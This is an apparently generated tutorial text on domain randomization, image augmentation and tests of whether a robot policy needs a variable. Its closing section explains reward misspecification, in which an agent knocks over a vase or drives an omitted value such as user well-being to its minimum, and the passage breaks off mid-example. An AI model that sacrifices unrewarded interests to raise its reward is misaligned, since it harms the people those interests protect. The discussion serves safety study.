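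Consistent with these results, Lee advises that when a task needs speed and accuracy, the designer should first measure the important properties of the robot and its motors, then randomize around the remaining uncertainty, and test the policy both on the standard robot and under conditions not seen in training. This advice suits fixed properties such as joint stiffness and latency better than friction and payload, which change while the robot is working.

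Some of a policy's caution comes from the order of training rather than from the randomization ranges. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains humanoids to walk in a human style. Its first policy for the G1 moved the ankles too stiffly on the real robot, so *HuMBLE* added rough terrain to the simulator. To keep the roughness from spoiling the style, it introduces the terrain only after the midpoint of the teacher's training, when the robot has already learned to move well on flat ground.

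## Object colour as nuisance and as instruction

Colour is easier to observe than friction because it appears in every camera image, but training can teach a policy to ignore it. Ignoring colour is useful when the robot has to put any cup on a shelf, but it is a mistake when someone asks for the red cup. The policy then fails like the one that ignored the coloured mat in the sliding-puck example.

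### Repainting recorded demonstrations

Many robot arms learn from recorded demonstrations instead of a reward. A person steers the arm through the task while cameras record, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. This is *imitation learning*. For one moment of one recording, the error to be reduced can be

error = |π(o, w) − a|²

where o is the camera image, w the instruction in words and a the action the person chose.

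Suppose the arm picks up a black bowl, and the designer adds a copy of the recording in which the bowl is red. The action *a* stays the same, so the error is low on both recordings only if the policy responds to both bowls the same way. With copies in many colours, the policy does best by relying on the bowl's position and shape. Training on such altered copies is called *data augmentation*, and it amounts to domain randomization without a simulator.

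Policies trained without such copies can fail badly when a colour changes. In *ReShoot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations of four tasks, such as putting a slipper on a shelf or a hollow cylinder on a hook, using only black objects. A policy trained on these recordings succeeded in 21 of 40 trials with black objects and in none of 40 with objects of other colours, although the movements were the same.

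Their remedy redraws the recordings in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the recorded scene in words and changes one attribute in the description, such as an object's colour or the background.
2. A video generator redraws the recording to match the new description. It follows the outlines in the original frames, so the objects and the arm stay roughly where they were.
3. The vision-language model rewrites the instruction to fit the new description.
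4. The new video and instruction join the training set with the original actions.

The team redrew each of the 100 demonstrations seven times, with objects in red, blue, green, white and other colours. A policy trained on the original and redrawn recordings succeeded in 19 of 40 trials with recoloured objects and 23 of 40 with black ones, so ignoring colour did not measurably reduce success in these tasks.

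Kim and colleagues also tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Adding redrawn recordings barely changed success on the standard tasks (96.5%, against 96.9% without them). On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the scenes, success rose from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 percentage points, came when the camera moved, although the redrawn videos never changed the viewpoint. The team's explanation is that the generator alters the appearance of the whole image, not just the attribute named in the description, which makes the policy depend less on surface detail in general.

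### Uneven gains from appearance randomization

*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a controlled study that found the benefit varies greatly between tasks. The researchers trained separate policies for seven LIBERO tasks. They replayed each recording in the simulator with different textures and lighting, which avoids the errors of a video generator. Each task had 15 demonstrations, each with four altered copies and one unaltered copy.

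In tests with new textures, the altered copies raised the average success rate by 10.0 points. Success rose by 48.3 points for putting two groceries in a basket, fell by 11.4 points for opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, and hardly changed for two other tasks. In the original scenes, the average success rate was about the same with the altered copies (87.2%) as without them (86.6%).

Recolouring the object to be grasped had no clear benefit. In some of the training sets, Jiang and colleagues also gave this object one of nine new colours half the time, then tested the policies on three colours absent from training. Success was 2.0 points lower than without recolouring when both cameras showed the same new colour. It was 0.5 points higher, well within the margin of error, when the colour was chosen independently for each camera.

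Recolouring made the policies less sensitive to the object's colour but no more successful. The researchers measured how much a network's internal description of the image shifted when only the object's colour changed, and divided that by how much it shifted when the robot moved on to another stage of the task. This ratio fell from about 0.16 to 0.05. Success may not have improved because the comparison policies had already trained with varied textures and lighting, and coped well enough with new object colours. By contrast, the policy that failed all 40 trials in Kim and colleagues' experiment had seen only black objects.

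Repainting also cannot cover differences that require a new movement. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) had a real robot arm put a fork into various containers. A white cup was taller and narrower than the others, so the arm had to place the fork differently. A video of a wide bowl repainted to look like the cup would be paired with the wrong actions. The team therefore suggests paying particular attention to physical differences when collecting demonstrations, because image augmentation is less likely to make up for them.

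Experiments in a simulator called Factor World suggest that designers need not combine every appearance with every physical condition. The experiments varied pairs of properties, such as table texture and object position, with ten values each. Covering all the combinations takes 100 changes to the scene. Policies that saw each value at least once, which takes about 20 changes, often did nearly as well.

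### When a colour word loses its meaning

Now suppose a red and a blue cube lie on the table, and the instruction is "pick up the red cube" or "pick up the blue cube". The cubes' positions are random. In each recording, the arm goes to the cube that the instruction names.

To help the policy cope with unusual colours, the designer uses a program that repaints both cubes in the training videos at random but leaves the instructions and actions unchanged. The arm still moves to the cube that used to be red, which may now be blue, and the instruction still contains the word "red". Across the training set, the cube that matches the word is no more likely to be the target than the other one, so the word and the colours together don't help predict where the arm should go.

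The best policy that can't use the colour word picks the right cube half the time. A policy that can use it always picks the right cube if its grasps succeed, so the value of information is 0.5, as in the one-shot puck task with a hit-or-miss reward. With five cubes of different colours, a policy that can't use the word would be right one time in five.

It can also succeed less than half the time. If training minimizes the squared error above, the best single action is an average, as it was for the puck, so the arm reaches for the point midway between the cubes and the gripper closes on empty table every time.

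Keeping some unaltered recordings limits the damage. Suppose half the training set is unaltered, and the program swaps the two cubes' colours in half of the other recordings. The arm then goes to the cube named in the instruction in 75% of the training set. A policy that always picks the more likely cube would follow the instruction every time, while one that reproduces the frequencies in its training set would follow it 75% of the time.

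A test with only one cube on the table can easily miss this error, because a policy that ignores the colour word still goes to that cube and succeeds. For the same reason, a policy trained on scenes with one cube each may never learn the colour word, even if every instruction matches the picture.

### Rewriting the instruction with the colour

The third step of Kim and colleagues' method is meant to prevent the mismatch by changing the instruction to match the object's randomized colour. When the generator turns a black bowl red, "the black bowl" in the instruction becomes "the red metal bowl".

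They tested this on a second robot arm, which had to put a cube on a tray. All 43 recorded demonstrations used a red cube. The team made a copy of each one with the cube redrawn in blue and an instruction that named the blue cube. They trained one policy only on the recordings and another with the redrawn copies. They then placed a red and a blue cube on the table together, which neither policy had seen in training, and asked for the blue one. The first policy delivered it in 0 of 21 trials, and the second in 9 of 21.

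This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the second policy understood the word "blue". Each training scene contained a single cube, so the policy could have reached the same training error without using the colour word. The team never asked for the red cube while both cubes were on the table, so a policy that always preferred blue would have passed the test.

Chance is a less likely explanation. With only a red cube on the table, the second policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials. If it had chosen between the two cubes at random and handled them equally well, it would have delivered the blue one in about a quarter of trials, with about a 1 in 18 chance of 9 or more successes in 21. Asking for each cube equally often would have shown whether the policy follows the colour word or prefers blue.

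The method may have reduced success on the original task, which used a red cube alone. The policy trained with redrawn copies succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and the policy trained without them succeeded in 14 of 20. With so few trials, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but a real loss of 20 percentage points would matter.

The second drawback is that, on LIBERO-Plus, the policy with redrawn copies had its largest losses in the tests that vary the instruction. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the method's rewriting of instructions, which makes the training wording differ more from the test wording. The effect was probably stronger in a policy trained only on redrawn recordings, where the method had rewritten 26% to 48% of the instructions, depending on the group of tasks. That policy succeeded in 77.0% of the standard LIBERO tasks, about 20 points below the policy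 trained on the originals, though the imperfect images must also have contributed to the drop.

The rewritten instruction can also be wrong, because the vision-language model bases it on the edited description and not on the finished video. If the description specifies a blue cube and the generator produces a purple one, the policy trains on a false label. The team says its next step is to check the video before rewriting the instruction.

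### A range of shades for each colour name

In *SLIM*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm, entirely in simulation, to follow instructions such as "Drop the blue cube into the green basket". The robot has to recognize colours from a single camera on its wrist, and real colours look different in sunlight, in shadow and under indoor lamps.

The team limited the task to four colour names: red, green, blue and yellow. They photographed real objects under several kinds of lighting and took 1,000 pixels for each colour. From these they calculated the average and variation of each colour's hue, saturation and brightness. In training, the simulator draws the shade of a "blue" cube from a range that covers the blue pixels, and does the same for the other three names.

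Shade is a nuisance variable within each colour range, since a pale blue cube and a dark blue one both count as blue, but differences between ranges are task-relevant. The policy therefore learns to ignore lighting and still tell blue from green.

Randomizing the shade within each named colour works only if the ranges don't overlap. If "blue" and "green" shared a fifth of their ranges, one in five blue or green cubes would have a shade that fits both names. A robot that saw such a cube on its own could only guess, so it would name about one in ten of the blue and green cubes wrongly. Using four clearly different colours avoids this problem, but the robot then can't follow an instruction about an orange or turquoise cube.

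Zhang and colleagues tested the real robot with two cubes and two baskets of different colours on the floor, and the 20 instructions per training run covered every pairing of cube and basket. A policy that ignored colour would pick the right pair at most a quarter of the time. Their policy completed the whole task in 78% of 60 trials, compared with 75% for a person steering the robot by remote control. This is much better evidence that a policy follows colour words than the single-colour test with the cube and the tray.

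The colour ranges are only one possible reason for the result. The team rated them "somewhat important", meaning on their scale that the system would have some success without them, but none of their experiments removed the ranges alone. The policy's design probably helped too. One part of the network marks the objects named in the instruction and estimates their distance, and another part chooses the movements from those marks and distances instead of the camera image. The robot therefore uses colour to find the right object but not to plan the grasp.

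### Randomizing only some of the objects

Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, randomize colour only on the objects that the robot handles. They mark these objects and, during training, paint all of them in one random colour per image. The policy also receives the marks as an input, so it can see where the objects are whatever their colour.

In one simulated kitchen task, the robot has to take the pot off the stove if a light on the stove is green, and put butter in the pot if the light is red. The policy trained with the paper's method succeeded in 88% of trials with a green light and 71% with a red one. A standard policy trained with random colours across the whole image succeeded in 25% and 19%, respectively.

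This comparison comes closer than any other experiment here to measuring the damage from randomizing a colour the robot needs, but it doesn't isolate that damage because the two policies also process images differently. Even on seven tasks with newly coloured objects and no colour signal, the standard policy averaged 19.1%, against 72.5% for the full method. A fairer comparison used the standard policy throughout and changed only the area that the program repainted. In three tasks with new colours and extra clutter, success was at most 2% with whole-image randomization and between 8% and 34% when the program repainted only the handled objects. None of these three tasks had a colour signal, so limiting randomization to certain objects also helps for reasons other than preserving that signal.

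Qi and Yang do not describe any task in which the instruction names the target by its colour, and their method would probably fail at one in its present form. If the program marked a red and a blue cube, it would paint both the same colour in every training image, so "the red cube" would have nothing to refer to. When the trained policy runs, a detector that finds objects from a text description marks them instead, so it might be able to mark only the red cube. The policy could then follow the mark without recognizing the colour.

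### Which changes to an image are safe

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal condition for a harmless change. A transformation f alters an image s in a way that depends on a random setting ν, such as the new colour. It is *optimality-invariant* if, for every s and every ν,

π(a | s) = π(a | f(s, ν)) and V(s) = V(f(s, ν))

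Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a given s, and V(s) is its expected return from s. The condition is that altering the image changes neither the action probabilities nor the expected return. Recolouring a cube meets this condition if the robot should pick up any cube, but not if the robot has been told to pick up the red one.

When the condition holds, the designer can train the policy to respect it. Raileanu and colleagues add two penalties to the usual training objective:

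G_π = KL[π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s, ν))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The first penalty grows when the policy acts differently on the altered image, and the second grows when its estimate of the return differs. Training maximizes the usual objective minus 0.1 times the sum of the penalties.

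The penalties enforce this sameness even when it is wrong for the task. Suppose a player in a video game should walk left to reach a coin, and the policy chooses left with probability 0.9. In the mirror image the coin is on the right, so the policy should choose right with probability 0.9. This correct behaviour gives G_π = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. The penalty is zero only if the policy chooses left with the same probability in both images, so it either favours the wrong direction in one of them or chooses left and right equally often.

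A designer can safely vary something the task depends on if the training data also changes whatever has to change with it. Flipping an image is harmless in many image-recognition tasks, because the label stays the same. In a game or a robot task, the designer would also have to swap the left and right actions. Similarly, when a cube's colour changes from blue to red, "blue" in the instruction has to become "red".

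Robot experiments show a similar problem with position. Jiang and colleagues drew the target object 10 centimetres away from its true position in the wrist camera's image and kept the original actions. Adding such images to the training set lowered success by 5.5 points on average, but by only 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when one of the seven tasks is excluded. Policies trained without the shift lost 33 points when tested with it. They depended heavily on where the object appeared, so the designer can't treat its position in the image as a nuisance.

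### Augmentation in sixteen video games

Raileanu and colleagues tested eight kinds of image change on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. According to the paper's appendix, cropping the image helped most in nine games, colour jitter (random shifts in colour) in three, and random convolution (a random filter that alters colours and textures) in two. Rotation and flipping each helped most in one game.

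The table gives the scores on new levels for nine of the games. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without image changes.

| Game | Best image change | PPO alone | With the change and the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | crop | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| Plunder | crop | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Ninja | colour jitter | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Climber | colour jitter | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Miner | colour jitter | 8.5 | 9.8 |
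| Jumper | random convolution | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| CoinRun | random convolution | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| CaveFlyer | rotation | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| BossFight | flip | 7.7 | 7.5 |

These gains are somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best of eight image changes using the same new levels on which it reported the scores. Even with that advantage, flipping did not help in BossFight, the only game where it was the best of the eight. The best change for a game is also hard to predict. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but colour jitter worked best in one and random convolution in the other.

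An average across the games suggests that many of the changes helped little, though the appendix does not list the ones that did harm. Agents that used a randomly chosen change at each update scored 103% of PPO's result on new levels, while agents that used the best change for each game scored 138%. Raileanu and colleagues also wrote a program that tries the changes during training and increasingly uses those followed by high scores. Agents trained with it scored 140%, and no one had to specify in advance which changes suited which game.

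The paper does show harm in one experiment, but the training method caused it. In three games (Chaser, Miner and StarPilot), agents trained without the two penalties on images that were turned grey or passed through random filters did much worse than agents trained with PPO alone. With the penalties, the same image changes gave results as good as PPO's or better.

The difference comes from how PPO learns. It divides the probability of an action under the updated policy by its probability under the old one, so the ratio should be 1 if the policy has not changed. If the program calculates the first probability from the grey image and the second from the original, the ratio can be far from 1 before any update. For example, a policy that chooses "jump" with probability 0.6 on the colour image and 0.3 on the grey one would start with a ratio of 0.5. The penalties avoid this because the main objective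 still uses the original images, and only the penalties use the altered ones. A designer who saw only the first set of results might have concluded that these games require colour vision, although the agents could learn them just as well when training included grey images.

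## How to tell that a randomized variable was needed

A policy can do badly after randomization for more than one reason. In the video games, the agents trained on grey images didn't need colour, but they failed because of how PPO compares probabilities. The rod-placing policy failed because it could not know where the weight was. Since the designer sees a low score in both cases, six tests help separate such causes, though each can mislead on its own.

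### Definitions of irrelevance

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, define what it means not to need a variable. Write x for everything the policy observes, ξ for the randomized variable, and Q*(x, ξ, a) for the return the robot can expect if it takes action a and then acts optimally. The variable is *policy irrelevant* at x if some action a satisfies

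Q*(x, ξ, a) ≥ Q*(x, ξ, a′) for every value ξ and every action a′

In words, the same action is best at x for every value of ξ. If this holds at every x, and the robot's actions cannot change ξ, a policy that takes the shared best action at each x is optimal in every simulated world. The value of information about ξ is then zero, and ξ is a nuisance variable.

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman placed this condition at the weak end of a scale of five. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists what has to be the same for every value of the variable:

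1. the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next
2. the return of every action, whatever policy the robot follows afterwards
3. the return of every action, if the robot acts optimally afterwards
4. the best action and its return
5. the best action

Each condition implies the ones below it. The colour of a box that the robot only has to lift meets all five. The depth of a hole that the robot should walk around meets the fourth but not the third, because the penalty for stepping into a hole grows with its depth. If the robot commands heights and is penalized for using energy, the weight of a box meets only the fifth.

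Ignoring a variable is harmless if it meets any of the first four conditions, but can be harmful if it meets only the fifth. Jong and Stone give an example with two steps. At the first step, action A earns 0 points and leads to a state where both actions earn 3. Action B earns 1 point and leads to a state where A earns 0 and B earns 1. B is always optimal at the second step, so the robot can choose well there without knowing which state it is in. But a learning program that treats the two states as one assigns them the same value, so it chooses B at the first step for the extra point and ends up with 2 points instead of 3.

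The failure in this example depends on the robot's first action changing the hidden variable, and a robot's action can't change the weight of a box. Walsh, Li and Littman also note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that the failure depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, can settle on a worse policy under the fifth condition, while methods that search directly for a good policy may still work.

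Real variables are often nearly, but not completely, irrelevant. If the returns in the third condition differ by at most ε, the loss from ignoring the variable is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the factor by which each later reward counts less. This bound is of little use for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 200R, but no policy can earn more than 100R in total, so a designer usually has to measure the loss.

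### Comparing informed and uninformed policies

The most direct test is to train one policy that receives the variable and one that does not, then compare their average scores over the same range of values. The difference estimates the value of information. A third policy, with memory but without the variable, shows how much of that difference the robot can recover by inferring the variable, as in Kumar and colleagues' comparison of walking policies.

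*Contextualize Me* (2022) compares a general agent with specialists on a pole-balancing task. The researchers randomized the pole's length and trained a separate specialist for each length. A general agent that did not receive the length scored at least 30 points below the specialists. A specialist is a good benchmark because it has to learn the task for only one value of the variable, but the designer has to train one for every value.

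*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) recommends dividing the two scores instead of subtracting them, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the difference by ten. The ratio is 0.5 for the single-shot puck with the hit-or-miss reward. The ratio works only when scores are positive. Under squared error, the informed policy scores 0 and the uninformed one −0.20, so the ratio is not useful.

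The comparison overstates the variable's importance if training fails to find the best uninformed policy, and understates it if training fails to find the best informed policy.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) encountered a clear case of poor training. They trained memoryless policies for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and tested them with body mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default and friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times the default.

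| Training for Half Cheetah | Average score over the range |
|---|---|
| Default mass and friction only | 5659 |
| Mass and friction randomized over the tested range | 3864 |
| Default physics, with one of five adversaries disturbing the actions | 6323 |

Vinitsky and colleagues write that the randomized policy did badly "despite having access to the mass and friction coefficients during training". This most likely means that the policy trained on the same range of coefficients as the test, not that it received them as inputs, because the paper lists its inputs as the ordinary observation and the previous action.

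Lack of information can't explain the result, because all three policies had the same inputs. The averaging in the training objective can't explain it either, because the policy trained on default physics had a higher average over that range. The randomized policy scored 2,459 points below the best uninformed policy in the table, so a designer who compared it with an informed policy would have overstated the value of information by at least that much.

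The choice of range affected how well training went. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, the randomized policy became the most robust. On two other simulated robots, Hopper and Ant, randomization already beat default training over the tested range (2662 against 1182, and 6743 against 6336). A sensible precaution is to score every available policy with the same inputs, including one trained without randomization, and use the highest score as the uninformed score.

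A policy given the true value of the randomized variable can also perform below its potential. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) reports tests of simulated legged robots crossing a beam 8 centimetres wide with an 8-kilogram payload. The baseline policy succeeded 41.7% of the time, and a policy that also received the true inertial properties succeeded 78.6% of the time. A policy that received learned features of the dynamics instead of the inertial properties reached 91.7%, so 78.6% was not the best that an informed policy could do.

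### Scoring each value separately

An average score can hide hedging, so the designer should also plot the score against the value of the variable. If the policy favors one value, the score peaks there. In the puck example, the compromise launch x = 0.12 has a squared error of 0 at a friction of 0.12, 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.36 at 0.3. A policy that identifies the friction scores roughly the same at every value.

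Average scores can hide large differences between test conditions, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They tested the policies on eight new combinations of high and low friction for the floor and the parts of the body. The policy trained with randomization averaged 1636 and scored between 1560 and 1710 in every test. The policy trained against three adversaries had a similar average, 1598, but scored above 2000 in five tests and about 600 in the other three. On Half Cheetah, breaking down the scores in the same way showed that the randomized policy did much better at low friction than in other conditions.

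Even if the policy isn't hedging, its score may drop at one end of the range because the task is harder there for any policy. The designer can compare each score with a specialist's score at the same value, since only the shortfall from the specialist is evidence of hedging.

A level curve can also mislead. The worst-case launch, x = 0.15, scores equally badly on the slippery and rough tables, but it hits the mark exactly at a friction of 0.15, between the two. Testing some intermediate values would show that the launch is a compromise.

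### Removing one randomization at a time

The designer can also retrain the policy with one variable fixed and the others still random. If the new policy does better on the real robot, randomizing that variable over the chosen range was probably hurting performance. If it does worse, the policy needed the variation, as Peng and colleagues found when they fixed the puck's friction in training their robot arm. This test doesn't show whether the variation taught the policy to adapt or only made it robust.

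The policies trained with and without randomization should be compared on the same test. A policy trained at one friction will usually score well at that friction, but that score doesn't show how well it does at others. The test should be on the real robot where possible, because simulation can rank policies in the wrong order.

Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues, in *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a reversal with a robot arm that had to reach a point and stay there. They randomized latency, motor response and sensor noise. The policy trained from scratch with all three randomized was the worst in simulation, within 14% of a conventional controller, while the other learned policies were within about 4%. On the real arm, it was the best of the learned policies. The best policy trained without randomization scored −72 in simulation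 and −142.5 on the arm. A designer who removed randomizations until the simulated score stopped rising would have chosen the wrong policy.

Testing variables one at a time can also miss pairs of variables that matter together. Jong and Stone point out that if the designer duplicates a necessary variable, each copy is irrelevant as long as the other is present, though the two together are not. Physical properties can behave similarly. The force needed to slide a puck depends on its mass multiplied by its friction coefficient, so varying either one teaches a policy with memory to handle different resistances. Holding one constant may do little or no harm, but holding both constant leaves the policy with only one resistance to practise on.

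Testing every pair usually takes too many training runs. Peng and colleagues' 95 parameters would require 95 runs to remove each parameter alone and 4,465 more to remove each pair. Removing whole groups, such as all the masses of the arm's segments, is more practical. Xie and colleagues did the reverse test on the Laikago, adding only latency to a policy without randomization.

A first check needs no retraining. Josifovski and colleagues took a policy trained without randomization and widened one parameter's range until the policy's score fell by more than 10%. They used this to choose training ranges, but it also shows which parameters can vary without much effect on the score. It doesn't show why the score falls, which can happen because the task depends on a parameter the policy can't observe or because the parameter makes the task harder for every policy.

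### Changing only the variable

The fourth test changes only the variable and records whether the policy's action changes. For an informed policy, the designer feeds in the same observation with two different friction values. For a variable the policy can see, such as colour, the designer recolours the object in the image. Changing the word "blue" in the instruction while leaving the scene alone would have shown directly whether Kim and colleagues' cube policy followed that word.

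Whether a variable matters can depend on the stage of the task. Jong and Stone used a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger from one of four marked places and drive to another. While the taxi is on its way to the passenger, the destination doesn't affect the best move. Once the passenger is inside, it does, except on four squares where the layout makes driving north optimal for every destination. Similarly, the position of a rod's weight matters when the robot chooses where to grasp, so a test on observations from a later stage could find no effect.

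A policy's action can also change with a variable when the task doesn't require it to. If two actions are equally good, training may favour one at low friction and the other at high friction. In the two-step example, one run of Q-learning estimated the values of two equally good actions as 3.00 and 2.60. The variable then appeared relevant, because the learned policy seemed to need it to tell the states apart.

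To check whether a variable is relevant, Jong and Stone repeat the training and apply a statistical test. They ran Q-learning 25 times on the taxi task, for about 75,000 steps each time. For each action and each value of the variable, they tested whether the runs were consistent with that action being at least as good as every alternative. They took the lowest p-value for each action, then the highest of these across actions. If this number is below 0.05, no single action suits every value, and the variable is relevant at that point. For the taxi's destination, the number was near 0 where the destination mattered and near 1 where one move was clearly best for every destination.

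With a recurrent policy, the designer can change the physics in the middle of an episode and see whether the behaviour adjusts. This test doesn't work for memoryless policies that don't observe the variable. They can't respond to it, so their unchanged actions don't show whether it was needed. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports this test on a recurrent policy that OpenAI's robotics team trained in simulation to turn a cube with a human-like robot hand. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the team redrew all the randomized properties after the 10th and 30th flips of the cube.

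The first flip was the slowest. The time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds, jumped when the physics changed, and fell again. Wiping the policy's memory also slowed the next flips, but changing the physics caused more failures. The team thinks this happened because the policy kept taking actions that suited the old physics.

Even a policy that never adapts can seem to speed up if the timing includes trials that failed early. Trials in difficult worlds fail sooner, so the ones that reach later flips are easier. The team avoided this by timing only the trials that reached 50 flips.

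### Reading the policy's memory

A recurrent policy may hold an estimate of the hidden variable in its memory. To find out, the designer trains a second, small network, called a *probe*, to predict the variable from the memory, then tests the probe in worlds it has not seen.

OpenAI's team trained such probes to guess whether a property was above or below its average, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The probes started each episode close to that, and as the hand handled the cube, their accuracy reached over 80% for its size but only 50–60% for its mass. The size varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and the mass from 36 to 158 grams, and the team had not trained the policy to store either.

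The team then had a probe place the cube's size in one of eight equal intervals. If all eight were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 3 bits. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely intervals. The team takes this as a sign that the policy stores only what it needs, but it could also mean that handling the cube reveals no more than that.

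The low accuracy for mass is similarly ambiguous. Mass may matter little for a hand that turns a cube slowly, or the movement may not reveal mass. A related policy that reorients a plain block stored more about mass, and the team suggests this is because it tosses the block. A probe can also fail because the memory holds only the combined effect of several properties, as can happen with the eight numbers in Kumar and colleagues' walking robot.

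A successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information. *RAPTOR* (2025) reports that a linear probe could predict a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio very well from the memory of a policy trained on 1,000 simulated drones. To check that the policy relies on this estimate, the designer would have to alter the memory and see whether the flight changes, much as the OpenAI team did when it wiped its policy's memory.

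The amount stored also depends on the training. Among four block-turning policies, a probe's accuracy in predicting cube size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest randomization to 83% for the one with the widest. The policies with wider ranges generally trained for longer too, which may account for part of the rise.

### Checking whether motion reveals the variable

Memory does not help if the variable has no effect on the robot's observations. The designer can check this before training a recurrent policy by replaying the same actions in simulators with different values of the variable and comparing the observations. If the differences are smaller than the sensor noise, no policy can infer the value from those movements.

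Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, studied this for a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, using a planner instead of a trained policy. Five times a second, the planner simulated many possible pushes in eight versions of the world, each with its own physical values. It then compared the block's actual position with the position each version had predicted, and gave more weight to the more accurate versions.

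Mass and friction gave no stable signal. Light or slippery blocks overshot in simulation and built up large errors, while heavy ones moved less and could match the real block by accident. If the real block moves 1 centimetre, a version that is slightly too light might predict 3 centimetres and one that is far too heavy might predict none. The errors are 2 centimetres and 1 centimetre, so the planner favours the heavy version. Over time, the weights drifted towards heavy, high-friction versions.

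Contact margins, which set how close the hand must be to the block before the simulator registers contact, gave a much clearer signal. The weights moved towards larger margins when the block was turning and away from them during straight pushes. On the real arm, though, adjusting the weights worked only slightly better than keeping them equal, and the difference was statistically inconclusive.

Dierking and colleagues limit their claim to a single planning interval, here a fifth of a second, and say that policies trained offline don't share the problem. Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy, for example, had a whole episode to detect friction. In a slow push, the block's position may reveal little about friction. This is harmless because the best action barely depends on friction either, but it is harmful in a task like placing the rod.

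A method can also reproduce the motion without finding the true value. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), the researchers attached a 4.7-kilogram payload to a four-legged robot and fitted a simulator to its movements. The fitted body was only about 2.44 kilograms heavier. Its centre of mass moved in the right direction, but some of its rotational inertias grew more than the payload could explain, perhaps because several wrong values compensated for one another. A designer who looked only at the estimated mass would underestimate how much can be inferred about the load from the motion.

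### Choosing a repair

The tests narrow down the possible repairs, but which of them will work depends on the real task. Memory may not be enough under severe disturbances. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) warns that policies then struggle to infer hidden properties from their history. The robot needs to probe first when the movements that suit the task reveal too little about those properties. Aoyama and colleagues describe this conflict as a key difficulty of estimating physical properties.

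Narrowing the randomization range can help even when the designer has only a rough estimate of a fixed property. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) suggests randomizing within a limited range around such an estimate.

| What the tests find | Repair |
|---|---|
| An unrandomized policy with the same inputs does better over the same range | Fix the training or the choice of range, then repeat the tests |
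| The informed policy does better, and the real robot can measure the value | Supply the variable |
| The informed policy does better, and ordinary movements reveal the value in time | Add memory |
| The informed policy does better, and only a special movement reveals the value | Probe first |
| The informed policy does better, and the value is fixed on the real robot | Measure it and narrow the range |
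| The informed policy does better, and nothing reveals the value before the robot must act | Accept the loss, and choose the reward so that the compromise is a tolerable one |
| Well-trained informed and uninformed policies do equally well at every value | None needed |

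## Telling an agent to ignore something it should track

Besides randomizing a variable, a designer can make an agent disregard it by leaving it out of the reward. In that case, comparing a policy that has access to the variable with one that doesn't can't show that the variable matters. A designer can also train a language model to give the same answer whatever the user mentions. Each method can be the right choice, but they fail in different ways and need different repairs.

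### Leaving a variable out of the reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Leaving something out of the reward implicitly gives it no value, so the robot may cause major damage for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such accident may not be feasible.

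Many omissions from a reward are harmless. A reward for lifting boxes needn't mention their colour, because the robot gains nothing by changing it. An omission causes problems when the robot can get more reward by sacrificing what was left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case mathematically. Their designer cares about L attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. They assume the following:

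- More of any attribute is better for the designer, and more of any rewarded attribute raises the reward.
- Resources are limited. Every attribute uses some, so lowering one frees resources for the others.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The agent keeps raising its reward towards the highest level it can reach.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower it further and spend the freed resources on something rewarded.

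Their example is a system that recommends articles and videos. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and no value can fall below zero. If the system raises the rewarded pair together and lets the other pair shrink together, the values change as follows:

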